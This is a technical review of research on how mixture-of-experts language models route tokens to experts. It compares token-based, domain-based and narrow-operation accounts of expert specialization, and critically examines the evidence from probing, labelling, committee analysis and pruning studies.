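*OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a project at the National University of Singapore and two other universities, made the fullest early case that experts respond to individual tokens. The project trained open models with 32 experts per MoE layer, two of them active for each token, and examined routing across increasingly fine categories of text.

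They began with domains such as code, books and Wikipedia, and found tokens spread fairly evenly over the experts. Code tokens went slightly more often to expert 21, and book tokens to expert 10. They also found no clear pattern across four programming languages (Assembly, BlitzMax, Java and Python). Natural languages did show a pattern in translated TED talks, where simplified and traditional Chinese tokens both went more often to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean tokens to expert 14. Among chat tasks, mathematics stood out, which they attributed to its many special symbols.

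The preferences were strongest for individual tokens. The token "ed" is the end of "preferred" and of "led", and "an" can be an article or the start of "another", yet each went mostly to a few fixed experts. Xue and colleagues call this "context-independent specialization": a given token tends to go to the same experts whatever sentence it is in. They also listed each expert's most frequent tokens and found related words together, with "have", "has" and "had" at expert 30 and "can", "will" and "would" at expert 31. Expert 21, which had looked like a code expert, favoured the equals sign, "and" and the line break. All of these are common in code and mathematics, so vocabulary could account for its apparent domain preference. (Wang and colleagues later saw similar surface groupings in a standard model trained at Ai2, a research institute.)

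The lists also show that routing wasn't completely fixed. Each token goes to only two experts in a layer, but the line break is among the top tokens of at least three of the five experts shown, so line breaks didn't all go to the same two experts. Context, or at least position, must have had some influence. The researchers found that tokens at neighbouring positions in a text tend to go to similar experts.

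Their second claim is that routing settles early. They compared saved versions of the model from different points in training and found that the routing profiles of the tokens "ed" and "an" barely changed, even though the team had meanwhile cut the proportion of code in the training data and changed the training objective. Their explanation is that an expert gets good at the tokens it already receives. Sending one of those tokens to an expert with little training on it would raise the loss, so training sends it back to the original expert. They infer that the router learned its assignments around the warm-up phase, the first steps of training, but the saved versions they released are 200 billion tokens apart, too far to date the learning so precisely.

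Fixed routing made OpenMoE skip some tokens. Each expert could process only a limited number, so when a conversation contained many tokens routed to the same expert, the model skipped those that arrived after the limit. Xue and colleagues think this is probably why the chat model's score fell from 4.69 on the first turn of a conversation to 3.26 on the second, a steeper drop than in two of the three dense models they tested.

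DeepSeekMoE showed the same dependence on token identity, but Mixtral did not, which is hard to square with its developers' view that its routing follows syntax. Xue and colleagues suspect that a model built from a trained dense one already represents meaning well when router training begins, so its routers are less likely to rely on token identity. OpenMoE was also a weak model, scoring 26.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and later researchers have argued that it was undertrained.

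### Reading word class from the route

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) later studied grammar more systematically in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*. They ran 5,000 English sentences through six models and recorded each token's path, meaning the experts that the router chose for it in every layer. For Mixtral, which has 32 layers and two active experts per layer, a path is a list of 64 numbers. They trained a small neural network on two thirds of the tokens to predict the word class (noun, verb, punctuation and so on) from the path alone, then tested it on the rest.

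They also measured how concentrated each word class is among the experts. If the model activates k experts per token, they took the k experts that handle the most tokens from a class and computed the share of the class's tokens that goes to them.

| Model | Active experts | Share of a word class handled by its top experts | Share under uniform routing | Accuracy of predicting word class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
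| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 0.86 |
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 0.82 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 0.75 |

The effect was strongest for punctuation, which reached 84.5% in one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE. Using only the highest-weighted expert in each layer lowered the accuracies by at most three points.

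Guessing the most common class of each written word gives an accuracy of 0.91, better than any of the paths. Antoine and colleagues argue that the paths still do well, because the network isn't given the word. But a path can reveal the word if, for example, "the" nearly always takes the same one. The network can then learn that this path means "determiner", even if the router isn't sensitive to grammar. The random split makes this easier, because the same words occur in both the training and the test tokens. A better test of grammar would be whether words that can belong to two classes, such as "run" or "light", take different paths depending on their class. The study supports the claim that paths carry information about words, but it doesn't show whether the paths depend on the word itself or its grammar.

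The low accuracy for OLMoE may be partly an artefact of how the experts were encoded. OLMoE's word classes are as concentrated as those of the other models, but the network seems to have received the experts' numbers as plain quantities, as if expert 12 resembled expert 13. This makes the prediction harder because OLMoE's 64 experts are numbered arbitrarily.

### Does meaning change the route?

If the router chose experts by token alone, it would send a word to the same experts whatever the word meant. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* on six models, including DeepSeek-R1, two versions of Mixtral and two of Meta's Llama 4. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others, as in carrying camping gear and sound carrying over water.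 They prompted the models to define the word in context and counted how many experts the two uses shared.

Some overlap will occur by chance, and more of it in models with few experts. They corrected for this with

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

where $o$ is the number of shared experts, $k$ the number active and $N$ the total. DeepSeek-R1 activates 8 of 256 routed experts, so two random choices would share 0.25 experts on average. If two uses of a word share 6 experts, the score is 5.75 / 7.75, or 0.74. A score of 1 means that the experts are identical, and 0 means that the overlap is no better than chance.

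In all six models, overlap was higher when the word had the same sense. A second experiment kept the sentence fixed and changed the word. Replacing "glorious" with "splendid" in "My last show was glorious!" changed the routing less than replacing it with "notable" did. The effect was largest in the middle layers and tended to grow with model size. Olson and colleagues note that earlier studies used models with 8 to 32 experts, which may have been too few to show such distinctions.

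This rules out the strict version of the token view, in which context makes no difference. But the effect is small. The same-sense and different-sense scores differed by roughly 0.06 or less, which in DeepSeek-R1 would amount to about half an expert out of eight. Even when the senses differed, the two uses of a word shared far more experts than expected by chance. The first experiment also has a possible confound, because sentences that use a word in the same sense are more likely to be about similar things. The second experiment avoids this by holding the sentence constant.

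Other evidence suggests that token identity matters less in some newer models. Lasy and colleagues predicted whether an expert would be selected from the token alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their predictions scored 0.56 for a layer of OLMoE but only 0.30 for a layer of GPT-OSS-20B.

### Why this view predicts that removal by domain will fail

An expert that mostly receives "of", "in" and "with" will be used as heavily on a contract as on a pathology report. An engineer who ranks experts by how much medical text they process will put it near the top, and so will an engineer who ranks them by legal text. If half the tokens in both kinds of text are function words, punctuation and everyday vocabulary, and the router follows the token, then about half of the routing will be the same in both. *The Illusion of Specialization* reports a similar pattern, in which a group of experts takes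 most of the routing in every subject.

The remaining tokens are less distinctive than whole words would be, because models split rare words into pieces. "Kenneth", for example, may become "Ken", "ne" and "th". The name of a drug may reach the router as fragments that also occur in surnames and place names. There may be no token that occurs only in medicine, which would leave a purely medical expert with no tokens to process.

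If this view is correct, a model reduced to its top medical experts in the keep test should do about as well on law as on medicine, because the top medical and legal experts would be nearly the same. Cutting deeply should hurt both domains. In the delete test, removing the top medical experts should damage all English text. Experts should be easier to separate for domains with unusual tokens, such as code, with its indentation and brackets, and Bengali, with its own script.

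But the argument depends on frequently used experts being hard to replace. Function words may need little processing in most layers, and another expert might handle "of" almost as well. If so, engineers could remove many of these experts with little loss in performance, and the remaining experts might still be enough for a domain even though the router never sorted text by subject.

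## The view that experts do narrow jobs around a shared core

Expert 59 in layer 14 of OLMoE mostly receives words such as "and", "of" and "into", but it contributes most in text about role-playing games, and its output makes words such as "raid", "dungeon" and "Damage" more likely to come next. A list of the tokens it receives would suggest instead that it specializes in connecting words. Herbst and colleagues take cases like this as evidence against both the domain view and the token view. They argue that experts carry out narrow operations, some of which matter in only one kind of text.

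*The Illusion of Specialization* disputes only the domain view, reporting that a few experts in each layer receive much of the router's weight whatever the subject. The two accounts are compatible, since a layer could have a few experts that do general work and many that do narrow jobs. But they rest on different evidence and imply different results from removing experts.

### Finding concepts in single neurons

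In a dense model, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the neuron hard to describe. Herbst and colleagues first tested whether neurons inside experts are more specific. They compared six MoE models with six dense ones on 58 concepts: 16 word classes, 12 features of LaTeX (the markup language of many scientific papers), 20 features of program code, and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit.

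Their method, k-sparse probing, tests how well a handful of neurons reveals a concept. (This k counts neurons and is unrelated to the router's top k.) For the concept "denominator of a fraction", for example, they collect tokens from inside and outside denominators and compute, for each neuron $j$, the gap between its average activity on the two kinds:

$$a_j = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{inside}] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{outside}]\,\bigr|$$

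They keep the k neurons with the largest gaps, train a simple classifier only on those neurons, and test it on tokens it hasn't seen. They measure its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tokens that were flagged correctly with the share of tokens it should have flagged that it did flag. They repeat this for k from 1 to 64.

The experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while the dense models needed many. OLMoE did clearly better than a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, did worse than Qwen3, which activates a sixteenth, but still better than its matched dense models.

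Two features of the method favour MoE models. First, for each concept, the researchers report the best result from any layer and any expert. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, while the dense model has 32 feed-forward networks, so the search had many more chances to find a good neuron in OLMoE. Second, they tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which can unbalance the sample. If 90% of those tokens belong to the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" scores 0.95 without using any neuron. On the balanced samples used for the dense models, it would score 0.67. Routing may therefore explain some of the neurons' apparent clarity.

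### Labelling experts by their effect

To describe whole experts, Herbst and colleagues ran two million tokens from the Pile through three models, in snippets of 32 tokens. They scored each snippet $s$ by the largest contribution that the expert made to any token in it, measured as before by router weight times output length:

$$\text{score}(s, E_i) = \max_{x \in s}\; g_i(x)\, \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$$

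They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, 20 of the 40 highest-scoring snippets for an expert, along with the words the expert's output made most likely at its strongest tokens. The model then wrote a one-sentence label for the expert. In a separate step, it received the label, ten more of the top snippets, and ten snippets from other experts in the same layer, and had to decide which snippets fitted the label.

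The labels cover about a thousand experts, from eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and scores were highest for Qwen3, which has the sparsest routing of the three models.

Each label was written and checked using only the forty snippets that activated the expert most strongly, less than 0.1% of the sample. If the load is balanced, an expert in OLMoE processes an eighth of all tokens, so a label can fit those snippets without describing most of what the expert does. The labels are also less distinct in early layers. In layer 1 of OLMoE, dozens are variations on "pieces of names and technical terms".

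In one of the failures Herbst and colleagues examined, Gemini labelled an expert in Qwen3 as serving "philosophical, legal, or logical propositions", apparently because some snippets mentioned Murphy's Law and Socrates. The expert responded to explanations and causal reasoning on any topic, including everyday and technical ones. The error was caught when the label was checked (the F1 score was 0.30), but it shows how easily a few striking examples can make an expert that performs a general operation look like a specialist in one subject.

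### Triggers and targets

Herbst and colleagues tested whether experts in OLMoE affect the model's predictions in the way their labels describe, since a good label doesn't prove that they do. They picked ten random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14, had Gemini write 20 test cases per expert from its label alone, and checked the cases by hand. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". For the role-playing expert, one case was "Drinking the blue elixir will restore 50", with the target "mana".

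They then calculated how much each expert in the layer added to the target's score. This is possible because every layer adds its output to a running sum, and the model scores each possible next word by multiplying the final sum with a list of numbers for that word. If an expert adds (2, 1) and the numbers for "room" are (0.5, 0.3), its direct contribution to "room" is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3. (The real calculation also approximates a rescaling step before the output.)

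In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor in its layer or at least among the top eight. In 80% of cases, it did not run at all on control prompts, which were written for other experts in the same layer.

The control figure is weaker evidence than it seems. OLMoE activates 8 of 64 experts, so an expert picked at random stays idle 87.5% of the time, and these experts ran slightly more often than chance on control prompts. Ranking in the top eight is also easy, because only eight experts run and idle ones contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score ranks there automatically. The better evidence is that the experts ran consistently on their own prompts and that many were the largest contributor to the target's score.

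Even so, the calculation can't show whether the model needs the expert, because it only adds up direct contributions in an intact model. If the expert were removed, another expert or a later layer might compensate.

### Roles at different depths

Herbst and colleagues sort the labels into four roles, with these examples:

| Role | Expert | Where it contributes | What it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
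| Word parts | OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Chemical and biological endings, such as "amine" in "glutamine" | Further pieces of rare words |
| Grammar | ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | "and", "or", "but" | Ways to continue the phrase, such as "like" in "boots and the like" |
| Subject knowledge | OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Patents and legal documents | "patents", "applications", "inventor" |
| Formatting | OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | LaTeX formulas | Closing brackets |

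They describe a loose progression, with word parts in early layers, grammar in the middle, subject knowledge in later layers, and formatting at the end. The patent expert doesn't fit this well, since it is early in the model, in layer 4 of 16. Some experts are narrower than any in the table. One in layer 44 of Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran and promotes place names and phrases typical of census reports.

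The patent expert would also satisfy most supporters of the domain view. To show that such experts aren't typical, Herbst and colleagues needed a measure that doesn't depend on labels. They sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and compared the mix of clusters for one expert ($P$) with the average mix for its layer ($Q$):

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

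The score is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no cluster in common. With only two clusters, medical words and everything else, the score is 0.15 if medical words make up 10% of the layer's mix and 50% of the expert's. They computed the score for the tokens an expert receives and for the tokens its output promotes, then subtracted the score that random sampling alone would produce.

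The two scores can differ widely. With 5,000 clusters, the LaTeX expert scores 0.07 for the tokens it receives and 0.35 for those it promotes. An expert in layer 9 has the higher score for the tokens it receives, 0.18 against 0.13. It receives fragments of Asian and African names, such as "iy" and "awa", but promotes a wide variety of other fragments. Counting the router's choices would therefore reveal the layer 9 expert's specialization but miss the LaTeX expert's.

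In the late layers, scores for promoted tokens rose sharply and were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that these experts perform fine-grained tasks, because a broad domain expert should already stand out with 10 clusters. That would follow if the 10 clusters were subjects, but their own example of one is a set of word stems ("analys", "synth", "correl"). Their example of an economics cluster comes from the division into 1,000. An expert for economics might therefore also look unspecialized with 10 clusters. The role-playing expert, which serves a single subject, scores 0.11 with 10 clusters but 0.42 with 5,000. The measure shows that late experts promote distinctive sets of words, but not how many of those sets belong to a subject.

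### The standing committee

*The Illusion of Specialization* looks for a group of experts that rank high in every domain, which it calls a standing committee. It tests OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have no shared experts, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has two. The text comes from MMLU, with its 57 subjects grouped into nine domains: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, computer science and engineering, social science, humanities, language, and business and law.

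The first step is to average the router's weight for each expert $i$ over the questions in each domain $\tau$:

$$c_{i,\tau} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_\tau}\bigl[G(x)_i\bigr]$$

The method then ranks the experts within each domain and keeps those that reach the top k in more than 80% of domains (at least eight of the nine). It computes the average and variance of each remaining expert's rank. An expert joins the committee unless another expert has both a lower average and a lower variance. Suppose expert A has an average rank of 1.2 and a variance of 0.6, expert B has 2.5 and 0.2, and expert C has 3.0 and 0.8. C is excluded because A is lower on both measures. A has the lower average and B has the lower variance, so both join the committee.

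To measure how much two domains share experts, the paper divides the number of experts in both top-k lists by the number in at least one. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. For lists of eight, this means two domains typically have seven or eight experts in common, whereas two random lists from a pool of 64 would share one on average. The lowest value was 0.53, for Qwen3.

In the layers that the paper highlights, the committees have two to five members and take up to 70.5% of the routing weight. Four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reach that maximum. But the model activates six experts at a time, so four experts that always ran and shared the weight equally with the other two would take 67%. The committee stands out mainly because the router chooses its members for every domain, and much less because they get more weight than the experts that run alongside them.

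The same arithmetic explains most of another finding. The paper reports Gini coefficients, a measure of inequality where 0 means equal shares and values near 1 mean that a few experts have nearly all of the total. The average is 0.90 for OLMoE, 0.92 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.95 for Qwen3, and the paper interprets the increase as a sign that larger pools strengthen the core. If the same k experts always ran with equal weights, the values would be 0.88, 0.91 and 0.94, with Qwen3 highest because it leaves the largest share of its experts idle.

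The size of the committee also depends on the definition. If one expert ranks first in all nine domains, it beats every other expert and forms a committee of one, even if the domains share many other experts. This happens in layer 1 of OLMoE, and nearly half of OLMoE's layers have a committee of one. In the full results, the committees capture the majority of the routing weight in only 15 of the 90 layers, none of them in OLMoE, although the abstract says they do so consistently.

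Committee membership also changes with the number of active experts. When OLMoE activated six experts instead of its usual eight, only 39% of the original members remained on the committee. With 12 or 16 active, fewer than 30% did.

### Reading the router at the last token

By default, the method reads the router's weights only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end alike, often with the same word and a colon, whether the question is about chemistry or law. The model's task at that point is also the same in every domain, which is to name a letter. A router that responded only to the current token would choose the same experts for all nine domains, and so might one that responded to the task. The high overlap is therefore what the token view would predict, and it is weak evidence about how the router handles tokens in the middle of a question, where the subject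 matter is.

Earlier results for OLMoE also suggest that the concentration is not typical of all text. OLMoE is trained to spread tokens across its experts, and Muennighoff and colleagues found fairly even shares on general web text. Expert 49 in layer 1 takes 21.5% of the weight at the end of MMLU prompts, but the shares could hardly be that even if it took as much on every token of ordinary text.

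The paper includes a small study of other tokens in OLMoE and Qwen3. Words such as "Which", "Suppose", "the" and "in" repeatedly activated committee experts across domains, while chemical symbols and financial terms were spread over many experts. The paper infers that the core handles reasoning and grammar and that the outer experts hold specialized knowledge. However, it counts a link between a word and an expert only if the link recurs in at least three domains, so a term used only in chemistry can't qualify, while function words easily do.

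An appendix repeats the committee analysis on 1,000 web texts from C4, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These texts don't end in a shared question format, so the format is a less likely explanation for any committees found there. Across the 14 layers reported, the committees had one to four members and took between 12% and 66% of the routing weight, so some experts rank high for varied text.

But the C4 "domains" are groups of languages (European, Asian, Middle Eastern, and English with Russian), so this test doesn't compare subjects such as medicine and law. The appendix also doesn't mention router measurements at any position other than the last token. Only 8 of the 28 places on the C4 committees went to experts that were also on the MMLU committee of the same layer. Chance would produce about one, so the overlap is real, but a core that serves all text should overlap far more. The strict membership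 rule may exaggerate the change, since an expert can lose its place and still run for nearly every text.

A smaller shared core remains plausible. The paper attributes it to sparse routing, while a rival explanation is based on the geometry of the hidden states. To determine the core's size, researchers would have to repeat the analysis over all tokens, using domains that differ in subject but not in language.

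### Groups that span layers

All of these measures treat each layer separately. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Specialization through Collaboration* that this may hide specialization, because the unit that specializes could be a set of experts in different layers. In DeepSeekMoE, for example, expert 21 in layer 5 and expert 3 in layer 6 often run for the same input.

To find such groups, they gave DeepSeekMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE 2,812 questions from MMLU-Pro, in mathematics, computer science, physics, law and psychology. For every question, they added up each expert's router weights over all tokens. This yields a large table $X$, with a row for each expert in each layer and a column for each question. They then looked for two smaller tables whose product approximates it:

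$$X \approx D \cdot R$$

Each column of $D$ is a group of experts, and $R$ records how strongly each question uses each group. The method favours a small number of groups, both overall and per question, and then splits them into finer ones. One broad group, which GPT-4 described as serving dates, symbols and calculation, split into parts for calculation and for key verbs. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check these descriptions quantitatively.

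The groups were more concentrated on a single domain than individual experts were. This fits the idea that each domain has its own combination of experts rather than a single expert. It is weaker evidence that the experts in a group work together. If the word "integral" always goes to one expert in layer 5 and another in layer 6, the two will appear in the same group even if neither depends on the other's output. Adding up the weights over a whole question also groups experts that ran on different words.

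Removing experts is a better test. When Tang and colleagues pruned the model but kept the groups for mathematics, its mathematics score fell by 5.7% of its original value, while removing those groups cut it by 21.7%. They report the same pattern for the other domains, with related subjects such as physics and computer science also affected. However, they describe the two sets of results as mirror images of the same pruning, so the two may not be independent evidence. An earlier version of the study, *Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), concluded more cautiously that domains differ in how much they rely on specialized experts, since pruning half the experts to suit law or psychology caused the largest losses.

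### What removal should do

If Herbst and colleagues are right, deleting the LaTeX expert should cause unclosed brackets in both physics and mathematics papers but leave clinical notes unharmed. Deleting the top "medical" experts would remove a mixture of narrow operations, such as completing chemical names or predicting statistical terms. The model would get worse at those operations in every subject that uses them, and its medical score might fall only on questions that need them.

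Switching off an expert can cause a narrow loss. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports an example from a model with a specially built router. Given the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", the model predicted "brain" as the next word with a probability of 15.6%, which fell to 3.9% when researchers switched off one expert. This is a large change in one prediction, though a model has many other ways to complete that sentence.

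*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) tested single facts, using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Switching off the experts picked out for a question removed the answer much more often than switching off random ones, though far from always. Switching off experts picked out for a different question did only 2 to 3 percentage points more damage than random removal. If the experts had a general role, removing them would have damaged the answers to both questions. The method worked less well on questions the model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, possibly because the model stores widely available knowledge more robustly.

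The committee account predicts instead that removing the few core experts should cause a general collapse, in law as much as in medicine. Masking them in DeepSeek-V2-Lite does sharply reduce its MMLU score. Removing outer experts should mainly impair specialized knowledge and have little effect on most text. For the keep test, this account predicts much the same as the token view, since engineers would keep the same core whether they used medical or legal calibration data.

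The prediction of a general collapse assumes that the experts with the most routing weight are also the hardest to do without. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested this assumption in *From Observation to Intervention*. They switched off active experts one at a time, at single positions in Wikipedia text, in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They then compared the damage with four statistics that engineers use for pruning, including how often an expert runs and its average router weight. Across 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model, no statistic reliably predicted which of the active experts mattered more.

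In much of OLMoE, few experts seemed to matter individually. Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight active experts in one layer, starting with the highest-weighted. In the five early and middle layers they tested, removing seven raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, equivalent to a fall of about 8% in the probability of the correct next token. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, equivalent to a fall in probability of about 35%. Pruning is harsher because it removes an expert for every token, and usually removes experts from many layers at once, so small errors can build up.

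## What the router responds to: the word, its context or the domain

Differences in vocabulary alone would send medical and legal text to somewhat different experts, so counting the router's choices in each domain can't show whether it responds to the token or the domain. To find out, researchers have to hold the vocabulary constant. If the word "discharge", or even a comma, goes to the same experts in a hospital letter and in a court ruling, then domain preference is a by-product of vocabulary. If it goes to different experts, the router must be responding to something beyond the word. On the view that experts do narrow jobs, the router's choice should change mainly where the surrounding text changes what the model has to do next.

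### What a linear router can respond to

The router's only input is the hidden state, which it multiplies by a fixed table of weights. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* builds a geometric account on this fact. Because the router is a linear map, two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. The paper's first proposition puts a limit on how far the scores can differ. For tokens $i$ and $j$ with hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$, and router weights $P$,

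$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j \rVert \;\le\; \lVert P\,\Pi_r \rVert \, \lVert \Pi_r (h_i - h_j) \rVert \;+\; \lVert P(I-\Pi_r)(h_i-h_j) \rVert$$

The left side is the distance between the two lists of scores. $\Pi_r$ keeps the $r$ directions that account for most of the hidden states in a sample and drops the rest. $\lVert P\,\Pi_r \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference along the kept directions. The last term covers the dropped directions and is small if they account for little of the data.

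In a small example, each hidden state has two numbers, and the router's weights for its two experts are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If $\Pi_r$ keeps both directions, the last term is zero and the stretching factor is $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41.

| Token | Hidden state | Scores of experts 1 and 2 | Distance from A | Limit on score difference | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2, −2 | | | |
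| B | (2.1, 1) | 2.1, −2.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| C | (2, −4) | 2, −2 | 5 | 7.07 | 0 |
| D | (−2, 1) | −2, 2 | 4 | 5.66 | 5.66 |

B is close to A and gets nearly the same scores. D is far from A and goes to the other expert. C is even further from A, but only along a direction that has no effect on this router, so its scores are identical to A's.

The same pattern appeared in the middle layers of five trained models. Pairs of tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but so did some pairs with different hidden states. Similar hidden states are therefore not necessary for similar expert use, as token C also shows, so the abstract overstates the result when it calls them both necessary and sufficient.

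They aren't quite sufficient either, because the router picks the top $k$ experts, and a tiny change can alter the selection when scores are nearly tied. In an appendix, the researchers report that when they kept only the 1,200 largest of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

The proposition is compatible with all of the views, so it doesn't settle the dispute between them. What routing follows depends on what the hidden states encode. Routing will follow the word if they mostly encode the word, and the domain if medical passages, for example, have similar hidden states whatever their wording. In a comparison of 100 general web texts with 100 mathematical ones, pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection, and texts with less similar hidden states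 used less similar experts. That would produce domain preference, but the two collections also differ in vocabulary, which could explain the result.

Each attention layer mixes in more of the surrounding text, so context should influence the router more in deeper layers.

### One word, two contexts

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* tested whether context affects routing by putting the word "apple" into an everyday text and a text about coding, and comparing the experts that GPT-OSS-20B used for it. The two uses shared most of their experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. The same pattern appeared when a six-token sentence was placed in an everyday and a medical setting. The researchers also shuffled or reversed the tokens of 16 texts, which made the router's choices less certain even though the vocabulary was unchanged.

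*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* gives a stronger example, from a model built specially for the paper. It compares the experts chosen for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank". At the first routing step, only 14.3% of the experts chosen in either phrase were chosen in both. The shared experts mostly handled function words.

These are single examples, and in both the word changes meaning between contexts. Olson and colleagues tested 1,000 sentence pairs and found that a word's sense changed the route only slightly. Changing a word's meaning is also a different test from changing the domain around a word that keeps its meaning, such as "patient" in a hospital letter and in a court ruling about that hospital.

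Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, had models solve competition mathematics problems 64 times each and recorded which experts ran as the models produced markers that appear in every answer. At the marker that ends a Qwen model's answer, fewer than 5% of an answer's nearest neighbours in routing were answers to a different problem. In GPT-OSS, routing at the markers that open the final answer separated low, medium and high reasoning effort with less than 1% confusion.

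They recorded the experts while the model was predicting the marker, though, so the token going into the router was the one before it. In the Qwen test that token could vary from problem to problem, so part of the separation may come from the word itself. The GPT-OSS test is less exposed to this problem because the text just before the answer follows a fixed format. Both tests measure whether context has a recognizable effect on which experts are chosen, and a small but consistent difference is enough to show that.

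### How much the word counts in each layer

Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, measured the size of the effect by having Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which activates 8 of 256 routed experts, write 851 versions of a sorting function in C. They grouped the versions that compiled to identical instructions, lined up pairs of programs and compared the experts chosen at matching positions. The table gives the number of experts chosen at both positions divided by the number chosen at either.

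| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
| 26 | 0.575 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 38 | 0.616 | 0.401 | 0.118 |
| Average of all layers | 0.649 | 0.483 | 0.175 |

Two random sets of experts would score 0.016. On average, two occurrences of the same token in different programs share about five of their eight experts, two different tokens share a little over two, and two random sets share 0.25.

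Overlap for the same token falls towards the middle layers, while overlap for different tokens rises. Hayashi and colleagues conclude that the token dominates in the first layers and context in the middle ones. But the same token has the higher overlap in every layer, so "dominates" is too strong a word for context in the middle layers. The effect of context is clearer in a comparison of 20 pairs of programs, where each pair branched off from a common beginning. Right after the branch, positions with the same token had an overlap of 0.578. Two hundred tokens later it had fallen to 0.294, or between three and four shared experts out of eight, although both programs were still sorting numbers in C.

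Programs from one prompt can't show much about domains. The overlap in experts between different tokens might occur because the tokens are all from C code, or because some experts run for nearly all text. At layer 14, one expert was among the eight for 67% of all tokens. The researchers would have needed text from a second domain to tell these two explanations apart.

The results are enough to reject the claim that routing ignores context, at least for this model. Xue and colleagues had reported almost the same thing for OpenMoE. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* attributes their finding to insufficient training. Hayashi and colleagues blame the method, because the OpenMoE analysis pooled all occurrences of a token and showed only one layer. When occurrences are pooled, a token that always goes to one of four experts looks rigidly assigned, even if context determines which of the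 four it goes to.

I find neither reply sufficient on its own.

 

Xue and colleagues displayed a layer well into the network, where context should already affect routing, and they saw no significant differences between layers. They also found the same dependence on the token in DeepSeekMoE, so undertraining could explain both cases only if DeepSeekMoE was undertrained too.

### Routes that follow no obvious category

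It is easier to show that context affects routing than to identify which part of the context has the effect. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* describes three cases in which routing did not follow the categories a human reader would use.

The researchers took solutions by 60 models to 30 competition mathematics questions and compared which experts were used most in each solution. Solutions to the same question by different models had about 60% of these experts in common, no more than one model's solutions to different questions. Two attempts by the same model at the same question overlapped far more. The experts used therefore depended about as much on which model wrote the solution as on which question it answered. This counts against inferring a text's topic from its routing, but it is weak evidence against domain experts, because all the solutions belong to one domain. A comparison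 with medical or legal texts would have shown whether 60% is high or low.

A second test used pairs of prompts with Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model. The two prompts in a pair were for different concepts in the same style, for one concept in plain or mathematical language, or for solutions in different languages. Expert use within each pair was nearly identical while the model read the prompts. Once the model began to write, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and this difference was not predictable from the prompts.

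The late layers of GPT-OSS-20B used almost the same experts for a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. The experts differed only once the model started answering. The paper's hypothesis is that late layers prepare the output, and that this model begins its reasoning in much the same way whatever the prompt. The overlap was weaker without the chat template, and ERNIE-4.5, a non-reasoning model, showed nothing comparable. A study that records expert use only while a model reads prompts could therefore miss domain preferences that appear when the model writes.

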